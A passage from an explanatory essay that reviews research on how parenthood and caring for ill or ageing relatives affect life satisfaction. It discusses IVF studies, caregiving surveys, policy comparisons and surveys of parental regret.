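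The answer depends on the couple. If they long for a child, not having one will probably disappoint them, and that disappointment is a real downside of staying childless. If they would be content either way, the comparison exaggerates what a child would do for them. The comparison may also make the results for mothers in the German study look better than they are. If the childless women's scores were low because their treatment had failed, and mothers scored hardly any higher, some mothers may have ended up less satisfied than before treatment. Similarly, part of the fathers' apparent gain may be due to the childless men's sadness.

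Australian records suggest that the disappointment of remaining childless after starting IVF can last for years. Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad (2025), in *Career, Family, and IVF*, used population-wide health and tax data to study women who had no children when they started IVF. About 22 percent were still childless five years later. The share of these women taking medication for mental health problems rose more than it did among women who had had a baby by then. The difference peaked at about 4 percentage points in the second year and then slowly shrank.

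The childless women earned more, because the mothers' incomes fell. Among women who had earned at least a full-time minimum wage before treatment, the gap averaged about 20,500 Australian dollars a year, or 27 percent of their earlier income. This average excludes the first year, when many of the mothers were still pregnant.

Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad also estimated the effect of IVF itself on women who stayed childless, by comparing them with women who would also stay childless but had not yet started treatment. IVF increased the use of medication by about as much as in the first comparison. Two years after women started treatment, it had also reduced their income by about 7,100 dollars a year, or 14 percent. The researchers suggest that women may lose working time to appointments, miss promotions or cut back on work in expectation of a baby.

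This matters for the German study because Huebener and Odermatt assume that any harm from treatment is similar whether it succeeds or fails, and so cancels out. The Australian figures support this assumption only in part. Medication use also rose among women who had a baby, but more steeply among those who did not. Failed treatment seems to do extra harm, so a woman who has been through it is a poor stand-in for a woman who simply has no children.

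The extra medication use almost disappeared among women whose partners had received treatment for male infertility. Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad suggest that these women may feel less guilt or self-blame. If so, some of the harm comes from how women explain their childlessness.

Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad report that *The Economics of Infertility* (2024), a study of Swedish records by Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues, found similar effects of involuntary childlessness on mental health and income. However, prescriptions don't measure life satisfaction, and they miss distress in people who never see a doctor about it. Some of the Australian women may also have stopped treatment because they were distressed, in which case the distress contributed to their childlessness. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that people who want children would be just as happy without them.

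### Having a third child

Chance also influences how many children people have. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are slightly more likely to have a third, and in most places a child's sex is close to random. Priebe used this to study 102,798 mothers in 35 developing countries, who rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 5.

Among mothers whose first two children were of the same sex, 69.3 percent had a third child, compared with 65.7 percent of those with a boy and a girl. Their average life satisfaction was 3.45 and 3.43 respectively. The calculation is the same as for the imaginary fertility lottery:

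0.02 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 0.55

A third child appears to raise life satisfaction by 0.58 points (standard error 0.26), according to Priebe's main estimate after adjustments. An ordinary comparison of mothers with and without a third child, in the same data, gave a difference of about −0.01.

Half a point is a lot on a 5-point scale, but the result is fragile because dividing by a number as small as 0.036 magnifies any error in the 0.02. For example, two brothers can share clothes more easily than a brother and a sister, which might make life a little easier for their mother whether or not she has a third child. Priebe found no sign that families whose first two children were the same sex owned more or lived in better housing. But a direct effect of just 0.0025 points would make the main result statistically insignificant, and an effect that small is hard to rule out. When Priebe used the birth of twins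 instead, the estimate fell to 0.28, with a standard error of 0.16.

The result applies only to mothers who had a third child because their first two were the same sex. Many of them presumably wanted at least one boy and one girl, so, like the IVF patients, they had a child they wanted. Myrskylä and Margolis found a different pattern in Germany and Britain, where the first child tended to increase happiness a lot and the second much less, while the third may have reduced it. Their figures for the third child are averages over all parents who had one, including those who had not planned to.

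### Whether money is the problem

Blanchflower and Clark think that money explains why parents appear less satisfied. Eurobarometer interviewers asked people whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past year. When the researchers adjusted for the answers, the difference in life satisfaction between people with and without children changed from −0.017 to +0.008. Among people under 45, it went from almost zero to +0.029.

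Adjusting for income doesn't have this effect. In American surveys, people with children at home were less happy whether or not Blanchflower and Clark adjusted for it. This makes sense, because two couples with the same income can be in very different financial positions if one has three children to feed.

Gloomy people might complain about both their lives and their bills, which would make money look more important than it is. To check this, Blanchflower and Clark used an international survey from 2017 and adjusted for how much people trusted others, which is also correlated with life satisfaction. The estimates for children hardly changed, so temperament probably doesn't fully explain the result for bills.

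But children are one reason people struggle to pay their bills, as Blanchflower and Clark acknowledge, so the adjusted figure leaves out part of the effect of having them. The adjustment helps explain why parents are less satisfied, but it isn't useful for telling a couple what to expect, because that includes any trouble they would have affording a child.

The adjusted figure is more useful to a government because it gives a rough idea of how parents might fare if someone else covered the expense. Single parents would probably benefit most. Single people living with children scored 0.093 points below single people without them, but 0.020 points below after the adjustment for bills. For married people living with children of that marriage, the difference changed by 0.017 points.

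### Whether family policy makes the difference

In *Parenting and Happiness in 22 Countries*, Glass, Simon and Andersson studied whether governments could make raising children easier by helping with time as well as money. They used surveys from 2006 to 2008 to compare the happiness of parents and non-parents in European and English-speaking countries. Parents were happier in some countries, including Norway and Hungary. They were less happy in others, and the gap was largest in the United States, where IZA World of Labor's *In the US, a negative correlation between happiness and parenthood* puts it at 13 percent.

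In their research brief *The Parenthood "Happiness Penalty"* (2017), Glass and colleagues scored countries on paid parental leave, paid sick leave and holidays, the cost of childcare and the flexibility of working hours. Parents were less happy than non-parents in countries where these policies were weak, but equally happy where they were strong. Monthly payments to parents made less difference than policies that helped them combine a job with a family. Unplanned births and larger families explained little of the gap.

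Glass and colleagues conclude that policy completely explains why parents are less happy in some countries. That is a strong claim to base on 22 countries. Norway differs from the United States in many ways besides parental leave, and although the researchers accounted for national income and birth rates, they could not account for every difference. People without children were also happier in countries with better policies. Paid holidays may well be good for everybody, but happier or more trusting societies may also be more likely to adopt such policies.

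Blanchflower and Clark looked for a similar pattern in 25 countries and found no link between family benefits and how satisfied parents were compared with other people. They present this as contrary to the earlier finding, but the conflict is smaller than it seems because Glass and colleagues also found that monthly payments mattered less than leave and childcare.

More seriously, the two studies disagree about particular countries. IZA World of Labor lists France and Spain among the countries where parents were happier than non-parents. In Blanchflower and Clark's data, people with children at home were less satisfied in both countries. One study measured happiness and the other life satisfaction, and the surveys came from different years, so both results could be right. But if a country's result can change this easily, its family policies can't fully explain it.

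The German IVF study also suggests that leave and childcare may not be enough to raise mothers' life satisfaction. The mothers had no lasting gain, even though German parents can share up to 14 months of paid leave and the state subsidizes childcare. Places for children under three are scarce, however. Huebener and Odermatt suggest that policies meant to help women combine work and family may have increased their double burden, in which a mother returns to her job but still does most of the housework.

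### What the size and direction of the effect depend on

People who have children later seem to do better. In Myrskylä and Margolis's German and British data, happiness declined among people who became parents young, while those who became parents at older ages were happier after the birth. Men with little education gained little from a first child. Older parents may have more money and feel readier, but some also waited until they were sure they wanted a child, so a 20-year-old wouldn't necessarily get the same result by waiting ten years.

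The effect of having children also depends on what people give up. Roeters and colleagues found that the effect of parenthood in Switzerland varied with how much paid work and leisure people had before. They had expected people with less active lives, who have fewer plans to give up, to adapt more easily to a child's demands.

The evidence is less clear on how the effect changes as children grow up. *Parenthood and Women’s Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context*, a study of rural Mozambique, sets out the theory that parents gain more from older children because older children need less care. Blanchflower and Clark found almost the reverse among Europeans under 45. Each child under ten was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction. Each child aged 10 to 14 was associated with slightly lower satisfaction, but not after the researchers adjusted for difficulty paying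 bills. Parents of toddlers and parents of teenagers also differ in ways other than their children's ages, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

*Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age* (Pollmann-Schult, 2025) studied 114,513 people aged 60 and over in 32 European countries. Parents' life satisfaction compared better with that of non-parents in countries where older people were more economically vulnerable, possibly because children who were expensive to raise can later help support their parents. Parents also compared better where social norms favoured having children more strongly. Some of the difference there may come from how people treat those without children, rather than from what children add to their parents' lives.

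If a couple in their thirties want a child and can afford one, this evidence suggests that the woman would most likely be more satisfied for about a year, then rate her life about the same as she would have without a child. The man might be more satisfied for longer, and both might find their lives more meaningful. The estimate for women could easily be a quarter of a point too high or too low, even if the German study has no hidden bias, and individual mothers will differ by more than that. Lower satisfaction is more likely for people who are very young, short of money or raising a child alone. It may also be more likely for people who never wanted a child, but the IVF studies can't show this because everyone in them wanted one.

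## Whether caring for a relative lowers life satisfaction, and whether choice matters

People who start looking after an ill or ageing relative tend to become less satisfied with their lives, and women often stay less satisfied for as long as they go on caring. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on parenthood, but the size of the loss is hard to estimate because caring can mean anything from doing a parent's shopping on Saturdays to washing and dressing a husband every morning. Part of the loss also comes from having an ill relative, which people would feel even if someone else did the caring.

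### Following people as they become carers

*The Well-Being Costs of Informal Caregiving* (Krämer and Bleidorn, 2024) analyzed 281,884 sets of answers from 28,663 carers, collected over roughly 20 years by household surveys in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia. The carers reported their weekly hours of care, how satisfied they were with their lives, and how depressed, anxious or lonely they felt. Like the researchers who followed parents, Krämer and Bleidorn looked mainly at how each person's answers changed over time.

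In all three countries, women were less satisfied with their lives after they became carers and remained so for as long as they provided care, according to *Informal Caregivers Report Reduced Well-Being, May Not Bounce Back Years Later*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the study's journal. Men's satisfaction fell only in Germany, and it recovered after two years of continuous care. Carers in Germany were also lonelier, men for the first year and women for three years or more. Dutch and German carers became more depressed and anxious.

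Parents' life satisfaction, by contrast, usually returns to about its earlier level after a birth. One reason may be that most babies eventually sleep through the night, while a father with dementia will probably need more help each year. In *The Hidden Cost of Caregiving*, an Association for Psychological Science interview, Krämer says care often starts with light tasks and grows as the relative's health declines.

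The number of hours spent on care mattered more than anything else Krämer and Bleidorn examined. When people spent more time on care, their well-being fell further, by about as much for men as for women. Krämer suggests that women may therefore lose more mainly because they do more of the work. Having a full-time job made little difference, and neither did helping with washing and dressing rather than only with chores.

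Most of these carers had fairly light duties. They averaged one to two hours a day, and Krämer thinks the most severe losses occurred among the smaller group who did much more. *The Dynamic Effects of Informal Caregiving on Caregivers’ Health* (Stöckel and Bom, 2020) found substantial and persistent harm to mental health among people who gave more than 20 hours of care a week. HealthDay's *Too Much Caregiving Can Harm Mental Health, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer study that found a higher risk of depression and anxiety above the same threshold, but much less harm when carers had support. The woman could easily exceed 20 hours a week, which is just under three hours a day, if her father lived with her.

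The three surveys had no questions about meaning in life. Krämer had thought that caring might raise people's life satisfaction if it gave them a sense of purpose, and he was surprised to find little sign of this. His results don't contradict the Spanish carers who said that caring added meaning to their lives, but they suggest that any such gain is too small, on average, to keep carers as satisfied with their lives as they were before they began caring.

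All three countries also have universal health care, and professionals there often visit people at home and do some of the heaviest work. Krämer thinks carers may fare worse in countries without such systems.

### Why estimates of the loss differ

Not every study finds a loss among people who look after their parents. *The Effect of Intra- and Intergenerational Caregiving on Subjective Well-Being* (Hajek and König, 2016) used interviews from 2002, 2008 and 2011 with Germans aged 40 and over. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.03 points lower when people were caring for a parent or parent-in-law, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women who cared for a husband or partner lost 0.2 points, or almost 0.3 standard deviations. Men who cared for a partner scored about 4 points higher on a 45-point scale of depressive symptoms.

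The result for parents is less reassuring than it looks, because the best estimate among women was a loss of 0.09 points, and the true loss could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.19. On a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, a loss of 0.19 would be about half a point, the amount the woman with the spare room stood to lose in the earlier examples.

The study could also have missed part of the loss. *The double-edged sword of becoming a caregiver*, a study of Norwegian carers, notes that people typically provide care for two to four years. A German daughter could have started and stopped caring between the 2002 and 2008 interviews without the survey recording it. More than half of the 7,511 people in the analysis had only one usable interview, so their answers couldn't show any change. Hajek and König also adjusted for household income, employment and the number of important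 people respondents saw regularly. Caring can change all of these, so the adjustment may hide part of its effect.

Hajek and König found that caring for a partner was harder on people than caring for a parent, whereas Krämer and Bleidorn found that the relationship made little difference. Both could be right, because Krämer and Bleidorn examined whether extra hours of care did more harm in some relationships than in others, while Hajek and König compared the two kinds of carer regardless of hours. An hour of caring for a partner may be no worse than an hour of caring for a parent, but people caring for a partner usually put in more hours. If so, a daughter who cares for her father in her own home may fare more like a wife caring for her husband than like a daughter who visits once a week.

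For *The Hidden Value of Adult Informal Care in Europe*, Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto (2025) followed 7,368 people in ten countries. On average, caring lowered life satisfaction by about 1 percent, or 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The loss was much larger among people who lived with the person they cared for, at about 6 percent, or 0.42 points.

Sharing a home may not explain all of this difference, because the survey defined the two groups differently. People counted as live-in carers only if they regularly helped with personal care, such as washing, dressing or getting out of bed. They counted as carers outside the home if they had given any of several kinds of help to a relative, friend or neighbour. The loss of 0.42 points may therefore partly reflect heavier work.

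Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto tried to deal with selection by using family differences that carers did not choose, much as Priebe used the sex of a mother's first two children. Being an only child raised the chance of being a carer by about 14 percentage points, while each sister lowered it by 10. The method assumes that brothers and sisters affect life satisfaction only by changing who does the caring, which is doubtful because a sister can also provide company. It is also less convincing for live-in carers, since many of them presumably look after a husband or wife, and having a sister should make little difference to whether they do so.

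Drabo, Fonseca and Leroux, in *The Impact of Informal Caregiving on the Well-being of Older Adults in Europe*, studied personal care given within the household in 27 countries between 2004 and 2022. They estimate that giving this care increases carers' depressive symptoms by about 25 percent and reduces their quality of life by about 6 percent. The 25 percent is relative to the number of symptoms people have to begin with, so if people who care for nobody average two symptoms, carers would average two and a half. The harm was greatest among people caring for a spouse and those who cared for a long time, and some of it remained after the caring ended.

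Unhappy people may be more likely to become carers, or carers may be unhappy for other reasons. To allow for this, Drabo and her colleagues used people's reports of caregiving in earlier interviews to predict whether they were giving care now. The method works only if past caring affects present well-being because people are still caring, or in ways the statistical model already accounts for. The finding that some of the harm outlasts the caring makes this condition harder to accept.

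### Caring for a father and worrying about him

Suppose the woman rates her life 7.5 while her father is well. Once he has dementia, she would rate it 7.1 with him in a care home and 6.8 with him in her spare room. If researchers interviewed her before he fell ill and again after he moved in, they would record a fall of 0.7 points. His illness would account for 0.4 of those points, whatever she decided, and taking him in would account for only 0.3.

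Bobinac, van Exel and colleagues (2010), in *Caring for and caring about*, call the loss of 0.4 points the family effect and the loss of 0.3 points the caregiving effect. They found signs of both among Dutch carers and concluded that the two effects may be similar in size, though they describe their results as exploratory.

Following the same people over time doesn't separate the effect of caring from the effect of a relative's illness, because illness and caring often begin together. Worry or grief may therefore explain some of the losses that Krämer and Bleidorn found. The same feelings could even explain the link with hours of care, since sicker relatives usually need more care and give their families more to worry about.

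For the same reason, a parent's illness makes a poor natural experiment. Some researchers have used it to predict who becomes a carer, then treated any fall in the carers' health as an effect of caring. Bom, Bakx and colleagues (2019), in *Health effects of caring for and about parents and spouses*, object that a parent's illness can harm a daughter's health even if she gives no care. Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto largely avoid this problem by using whether a woman has sisters, which doesn't cause her father's illness.

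Bom and colleagues estimated the effect of giving care separately from the effect of having a severely ill relative. They used four yearly surveys of nearly 8,000 Dutch people aged 45 to 64, who reported whether they had given care in the past year and whether their partner or a close relative had become severely ill. The researchers adjusted for each person's health the year before, so that carers who were already unwell would not distort the result. Caring and severe illness in the family each lowered scores on a 100-point mental health scale by about 1 percent. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, they found both effects on mental health only among women.

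When Bom and colleagues left family illness out of their analysis, their estimate of the effect of caring rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. This suggests that worry about a sick relative may not seriously distort other studies. But they counted only illnesses that had become severe within the past year, and dementia usually develops slowly. A daughter whose father had been getting worse for five years might not have reported a new illness, and they could then have mistaken her worry for an effect of caring.

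Stöckel and Bom, too, attribute the harm they found among people with heavy duties to the strain of caring rather than to concern for the relative. Overall, the evidence suggests that caring itself does some harm, especially when it takes many hours. The half-point loss in the earlier examples is therefore plausible for a daughter who lives with her father, but probably too high if it includes distress she would have felt anyway.

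But the two effects may not add up. Bom and colleagues found signs that caring does more harm when the relative is severely ill. The woman's worry could also depend on where her father lives. If he lived with her, she might sleep better because she could hear that he was safe in the next room, or worse because she lay awake listening for the front door.

The difference also matters for how to help carers. If someone else looked after the woman's father for a week, she could catch up on sleep, but he would still have dementia.

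### Carers' physical health and memory

*Dynamics of later-life caregiving and health* (Bertogg, Präg and Raiber, 2025) reports that most studies find harm to carers' mental health and well-being, but that findings on physical health are mixed. It cites studies of mortality, self-rated health and physical decline after people become carers, all of which found little sign of harm.

Selection may explain some of these results. Bom and colleagues point out that people in very poor health can't look after anybody. Carers might therefore live as long as other people because they were healthier at the start, even if caring did them some harm. But selection can also work the other way, since people too ill for paid work may have more time to care for a parent.

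Bertogg and colleagues followed 20,217 people aged 50 and over in England for up to 20 years and compared each person's results over time. They measured memory with two tests and used blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and other physical signs to measure allostatic load, the wear and tear that long-term stress causes in the body. They expected health to decline when people began caring and to partly recover when they stopped.

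Caring was associated with better memory in both men and women, but not with lower allostatic load. Neither result depended on how intensively people cared. Bertogg and colleagues suggest that carers may keep their minds active by learning new skills, keeping track of medicines and dealing with more people.

People may also stop looking after a relative, or never start, because their own memory is beginning to fail. Comparing people with themselves doesn't rule this out. The survey's definition of caring was also broad. In the first round, 22 percent of carers looked after a grandchild, almost as many as looked after a parent (23 percent). Time with a curious grandchild may do more for a carer's memory than time with a parent who has memory problems.

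Even if caring does protect memory, a carer's own rating of her life should already include whatever satisfaction she gets from a sharper mind.

### Putting a price on the loss

Some economists express carers' losses in money so that governments can compare them with the cost of care homes and other services. One method uses the wage of a professional carer, and another uses the pay that a family carer gives up. Neither reflects whether carers find the work exhausting or rewarding. Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto instead estimate how much life satisfaction people lose by caring, then work out what loss of income would lower it by the same amount.

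Suppose that *b* measures how strongly life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and that caring changes life satisfaction by *c*, which is negative. Someone with income *Y* would be equally satisfied if she stopped caring and her income fell by an amount *P*, where:

*b* × ln(*Y* − *P*) = *b* × ln(*Y*) + *c*

Solving this for *P* gives the formula they use:

*P* = *Y* × (1 − e^(*c*/*b*))

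The price depends on how much extra income raises life satisfaction as well as on how much caring lowers it. For example, if the woman earns €30,000 a year, *b* is 0.5 and caring lowers her life satisfaction by 0.2 points, the price is about €9,900. If extra income raised her satisfaction only half as much, so that *b* was 0.25, the price would rise to about €16,500, even though caring would still lower her satisfaction by 0.2 points.

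Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto estimate that carers would need an average of €13,101 a year in extra income to make up for the life satisfaction they lost. The figure was €36,693 for carers who lived with the person they cared for and €9,324 for other carers. The average losses were less than half a point out of 10, and the average carer lost only 0.07 points, which they might not even notice. The sums are large because extra income did little for people's life satisfaction in this survey.

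They describe the price as the payment that would make carers as satisfied as other people. Strictly, the formula gives the income a carer could give up to be free of caring, without becoming less satisfied. The payment needed to make up for continuing to care is larger, because each extra euro adds less satisfaction than the one before. In the first example, it would be about €14,800 instead of €9,900.

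The average price per hour of care was €9.55, ranging from about €5 in Spain to €22 in Switzerland. Yet the yearly price was highest in Spain, at €28,196. If the hourly price is the yearly price divided by hours of care, the average Spanish carer would work more than 15 hours a day and the average Swiss carer less than two. Spain does have more live-in carers, but an average of 15 hours is hard to believe, so comparisons between countries may be unreliable.

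A government could use such prices when deciding how much to spend on help for carers. They are less useful to the woman, because a price of €36,693 covers only her own life satisfaction. If she is acting from what Sen calls commitment, she also has other reasons for taking her father in, and might not send him to a care home even if she were offered that amount.

### Carers who feel they had a choice

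All of these averages combine people who chose to care with people who felt they had to. Al-Janabi, Carmichael and Oyebode (2017), in *Informal care*, compared the two groups using a postal survey of residents of Bristol, England. Of the 1,100 carers who responded, 798 answered a question about whether they had a free choice about caring. The survey also included questions about whether they cared out of duty, whether there was anyone else to do it, and whether there was money for paid care.

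The researchers sorted these carers into three groups. Some said they had a free choice and mentioned none of the three constraints. Others said they had a free choice but mentioned at least one constraint. The rest said they had no free choice.

| | Free choice | Constrained choice | No free choice | Non-carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of carers | 32.6% | 48.7% | 18.7% | – |
| Life satisfaction (1–10) | 7.54 | 7.07 | 6.58 | 7.35 |
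| Very or quite happy | 93.8% | 86.4% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Caring for 50 hours a week or more | 7.7% | 23.2% | 35.8% | – |
| Main carer | 17.9% | 46.5% | 65.0% | – |

Overall, carers were about 0.2 points less satisfied with life than non-carers. But carers who had a free choice about caring were nearly a point more satisfied than those who didn't. They also scored slightly higher than non-carers, though that difference could be due to chance.

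Carers with a free choice also had much lighter duties. Fewer than one in five were the main carer, compared with almost two thirds of those who felt they had no choice. When Al-Janabi and colleagues adjusted for hours, tasks, the carer's own health and other circumstances, the gap between these two groups shrank from 0.96 to 0.72 points. The gap between carers with a constrained choice and those with no choice hardly changed, falling from 0.49 to 0.45. Differences in workload therefore explain only part of the pattern.

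The woman with the spare room would probably belong to the middle group. She could put her father in a care home, but if she said that looking after him was her duty, the researchers would call her choice constrained. Many people who make demanding commitments would fall into this group, because they often make them out of a sense of duty. So it would be a mistake to treat only the first group, with its high scores and light caregiving tasks, as people who chose to care.

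The survey can't show that having a choice makes carers more satisfied. People who are already healthier and happier may be better able to say no, or may feel more in control of their lives. Al-Janabi and colleagues also suggest that carers may cope better if they believe they chose the role. The belief could then improve their well-being even if it were not quite true.

How the caring turns out could also affect how people remember the decision. Suppose two daughters take in their mothers in identical circumstances. One mother stays cheerful, and her daughter later says she chose to take her in. The other shouts through the night, and her daughter says she had no choice. In a survey, the daughter who reported a choice would be happier, but the mothers' behaviour would explain both the difference in happiness and the different answers about choice.

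Better evidence comes from asking carers about choice first and measuring their well-being later. Pertl, Sooknarine-Rajpatty and colleagues (2019), in *Caregiver Choice and Caregiver Outcomes*, did this with about 250 people in Ireland who were looking after a spouse or partner with dementia. On average, the carers were about 70, had been caring for about five years and spent 12 hours a day on it.

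Only 18 percent of the caregivers felt they had a choice in taking on the responsibility. Yet when asked how voluntary their caring was, from 1 ("no choice") to 9 ("completely voluntary"), nearly three quarters answered above the midpoint, and the most common answer was 9. People can evidently feel that they had no alternative and still care willingly. Frankfurt's account of love offers one explanation: someone who loves her husband may find it unthinkable to leave his care to others, yet not feel forced to care for him.

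A year later, the researchers interviewed 151 people who were still caring at home. They adjusted for earlier well-being, age, sex and the severity of the partner's condition. Neither answer about choice predicted burden, stress, anxiety, depression or quality of life. Carers who had described their role as more voluntary did report more benefits from it, such as feeling useful or appreciated. Their partners were also less likely to have moved into long-term care, with each extra point on the nine-point scale associated with 12 percent lower odds. Pertl and colleagues warn that, because they tested so many outcomes, these two results could be due to chance.

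This counts against the idea that having a choice protects carers, but doesn't rule it out. With 151 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The carers had also been caring for years, so if having a choice had made them happier early on, adjusting for earlier well-being would have removed that benefit from the results. But even in the first interviews, the researchers found few links between choice and well-being.

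The Irish answers also support the suspicion that people's view of the decision changes with their circumstances. About 19 percent of those still caring after a year changed their answer about whether they had had a choice, although the decision was years in the past. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, like that in answers about life satisfaction.

The two studies may differ partly because their carers were in such different situations. In Bristol, 69 percent gave less than 20 hours of care a week. Having chosen the role may make more difference to someone who visits her father three evenings a week than to someone who can't leave her husband alone. How much freedom the second carer has now may matter more than whether she chose the role.

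Both groups of researchers make a similar distinction between choosing to become a carer and having choices within the role, but neither measured the second kind of choice. For the woman with the spare room, it would include being able to keep her job, have someone else sit with her father at night, and move him to a care home if living together became too much.

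## Whether parents and carers endorse their commitments with good reason

If the woman with the spare room would lose half a point of life satisfaction by taking her father in, the case for doing it depends heavily on her judgement that it would be worth it. Many parents and carers make such a judgement beforehand and stand by it years later. They may be right, because they care about things besides their own happiness. But they may also have misjudged what they were taking on, or have talked themselves into being content with it.

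### Choosing against one's own happiness

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. The study presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 Americans: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample, and Cornell students. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that pays $140,000 but leaves time for only 6. Respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

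Across all scenarios, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. In Denver, 12 percent of people expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 percent did the reverse. If people had just answered carelessly, the mismatches would probably have been more evenly split.

Students chose against their own predicted happiness more often when more was at stake. Among those who expected one option to make them happier, 5 percent chose the other when deciding between an apple and an orange, 17 percent when deciding between flying home for Thanksgiving and saving the fare, and 38 percent when deciding between following a passion and taking a more practical career. Most of those who did so in the Thanksgiving scenario thought they would be happier with their families but kept the money, so people who choose against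 their own happiness are not always making a sacrifice for somebody else.

The students also compared the options on 11 other features. Their own happiness predicted their choices far better than anything else. A sense of purpose was the next best predictor, followed by control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. When Benjamin and colleagues asked for explanations, many students mentioned trade-offs between their own happiness and that of family and friends. Alex Rees-Jones, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *Most Choose Cash Over Happiness, Study Shows* that some respondents expected their families to be happier if they took the better-paid option.

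Only 7 percent of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret one. Some psychologists would call all the mismatched choices mistakes, because they equate a person's welfare with the quality of her experience. The survey can't settle that dispute, since both sides can accept its results.

The choices were hypothetical, and none involved having a child or caring for a relative. Asking the same people what would make them happier and what they would choose may also have encouraged them to give different answers. When each person answered only one of these questions, the average gap between predicted happiness and choice shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But a single scenario can miss people whose two answers would differ only at another income. In a choice between an easier life and lasting fame, about 12 percent of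 people gave mismatched answers at any one income, while 22 percent did so for at least one of three incomes.

Matching answers are also ambiguous. Someone may choose the better-paid job because she wants happiness and thinks money will bring it, or she may want the money anyway and assume that getting what she wants will make her happy. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, dealt with this by stating in each option how happy the life would be. Nearly 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of lives, one happier and the other with more of something else. One choice was between a satisfying life with no children and an unsatisfying life with three.

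About 60 percent of answers favoured the happier life, but the figure depended on what people had to give up for it. In the UK, 77 percent preferred satisfaction to a successful career, and only 31 percent preferred it to excellent health. When the alternative was three children, between 61 and 66 percent chose satisfaction. More than a third chose the life with three children, even though they were told they would not be satisfied with it. Some of those who chose satisfaction may not have wanted three children.

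Parents were less likely than people without children to choose the happier life. In the UK, the gap was 5 percentage points for people with one child, 8 for those with two, and 10 for those with three or more, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Perhaps people who care less about happiness have more children, or perhaps raising children changes what people care about.

Parents may also be defending the lives they already have. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,000 people to choose between happiness and physical health. Happier people tended to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. Similarly, richer people in the earlier study tended to prefer money to happiness. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy* speculates that people whose wealth has disappointed them find it easier to pretend happiness doesn't matter than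 to question the goal of getting rich. If so, parents who say happiness isn't everything may be doing the same.

### How many parents regret having children

Most parents say they would have children again. *How many parents regret having children* (Piotrowski, 2021) describes surveys from the United States and Germany and adds two from Poland. The Polish results appear in Science Norway's *How many people actually regret having children?*. *I love my children but, if I could go back in time* (Ivanski, 2026) reports a British survey and gives an estimate for Canada.

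| Country | Who answered | What counted as regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | Parents over 45 | Would have no children if they could "do it once again" | 7% |
| Germany, 2016 | Parents aged 18 and over | Agreed that they would not want children if they could choose again | 8% fully, another 11% partly |
| Poland, 2021 | Parents aged 18–40 in one survey, 18–30 in the other | Would choose a life without children if they could go back in time | 10–13% |
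| United Kingdom, 2021 | Parents | Reported some degree of regret about having children | 8% |
| Canada, 2026 | 462 parents | Regretted becoming a parent | About 10% |

These figures are a poor guide to which country's parents regret parenthood most. The German share more than doubles if partial agreement counts. The American figure comes only from people over 45, who answered a question about how many children they would have. The Polish parents had to choose between yes and no, and in the larger age group their children were about six years old on average. The *Parental Regret Scale*, a newer questionnaire by Piotrowski, Mikolajczak and Roskam, allows for degrees of regret. Parents rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "Having a child (children) was a bad decision".

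Regret doesn't seem to disappear as children grow up. Villiger (2023) notes in *Rational transformative decision-making* that the age of the children made little difference to parents' answers in the German survey, though this compares different families rather than the same families over time.

In Poland, regret about having children was most common among single parents and those with money or health problems. Piotrowski also found that parents with regrets were more likely to be burned out and to have had difficult childhoods themselves. These parents may be unhappy because they regret the decision, but unhappiness could also make any past decision look worse.

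The true figures could be higher, because regret is hard to admit. Ivanski quotes a mother, interviewed by the sociologist Orna Donath, who tried to tell her friends about her regret and was told to be thankful for what she had. A parent can also regret becoming one and still love her children, as the title of Ivanski's dissertation suggests. She may then say no to a survey question about regret if she thinks it is about her daughter rather than her own life.

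There seem to be no comparable national surveys of carers. Most of the Irish dementia carers called their caring voluntary, but that doesn't mean they would do it again. Surveys of current carers would also miss some of the people with most to regret. A daughter who found living with her father unbearable might move him to a care home after three months, and would then no longer count as a carer. Parents can't leave the role so easily, so surveys of them are more informative about regret.

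### Whether parents talk themselves into it

People who can't undo a decision have a motive to think well of it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict, and they ease the discomfort by changing one of those beliefs. A father who thinks of himself as sensible and has just learned how much his children will cost him might decide that they are well worth the money.

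Eibach and Mock (2011) tested this idea in *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments*. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood* describes their first experiment, in which 80 parents of children under 18 read that raising a child to that age costs more than $190,000. Half of them also read that grown children often give their ageing parents money and practical help. All the parents then said whether they felt uneasy or bothered, and how much they agreed with statements like the claim that nothing is more rewarding than raising a child.

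Parents who had read only about the costs idealized parenthood more than the other parents did. They also felt more uneasy than the others if the researchers measured their unease straight away, but not if they could praise parenthood first, as you would expect if idealizing parenthood relieves the unease.

In a second experiment, parents who had read only about the costs of raising children said they enjoyed time with their children more and planned to spend more of their next day off with them. In Scientific American's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*, Eibach says parents justify the expense by convincing themselves that raising children is "such an enjoyable thing to do", which leads them to spend more time with their children.

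The comparison has a weakness, because every parent read about the costs. Reading about help in old age may have made some parents think of children as an investment and feel less sentimental about them. If so, the costs may not have made anyone idealize parenthood. The results for unease make this explanation less likely, but they come from a small experiment.

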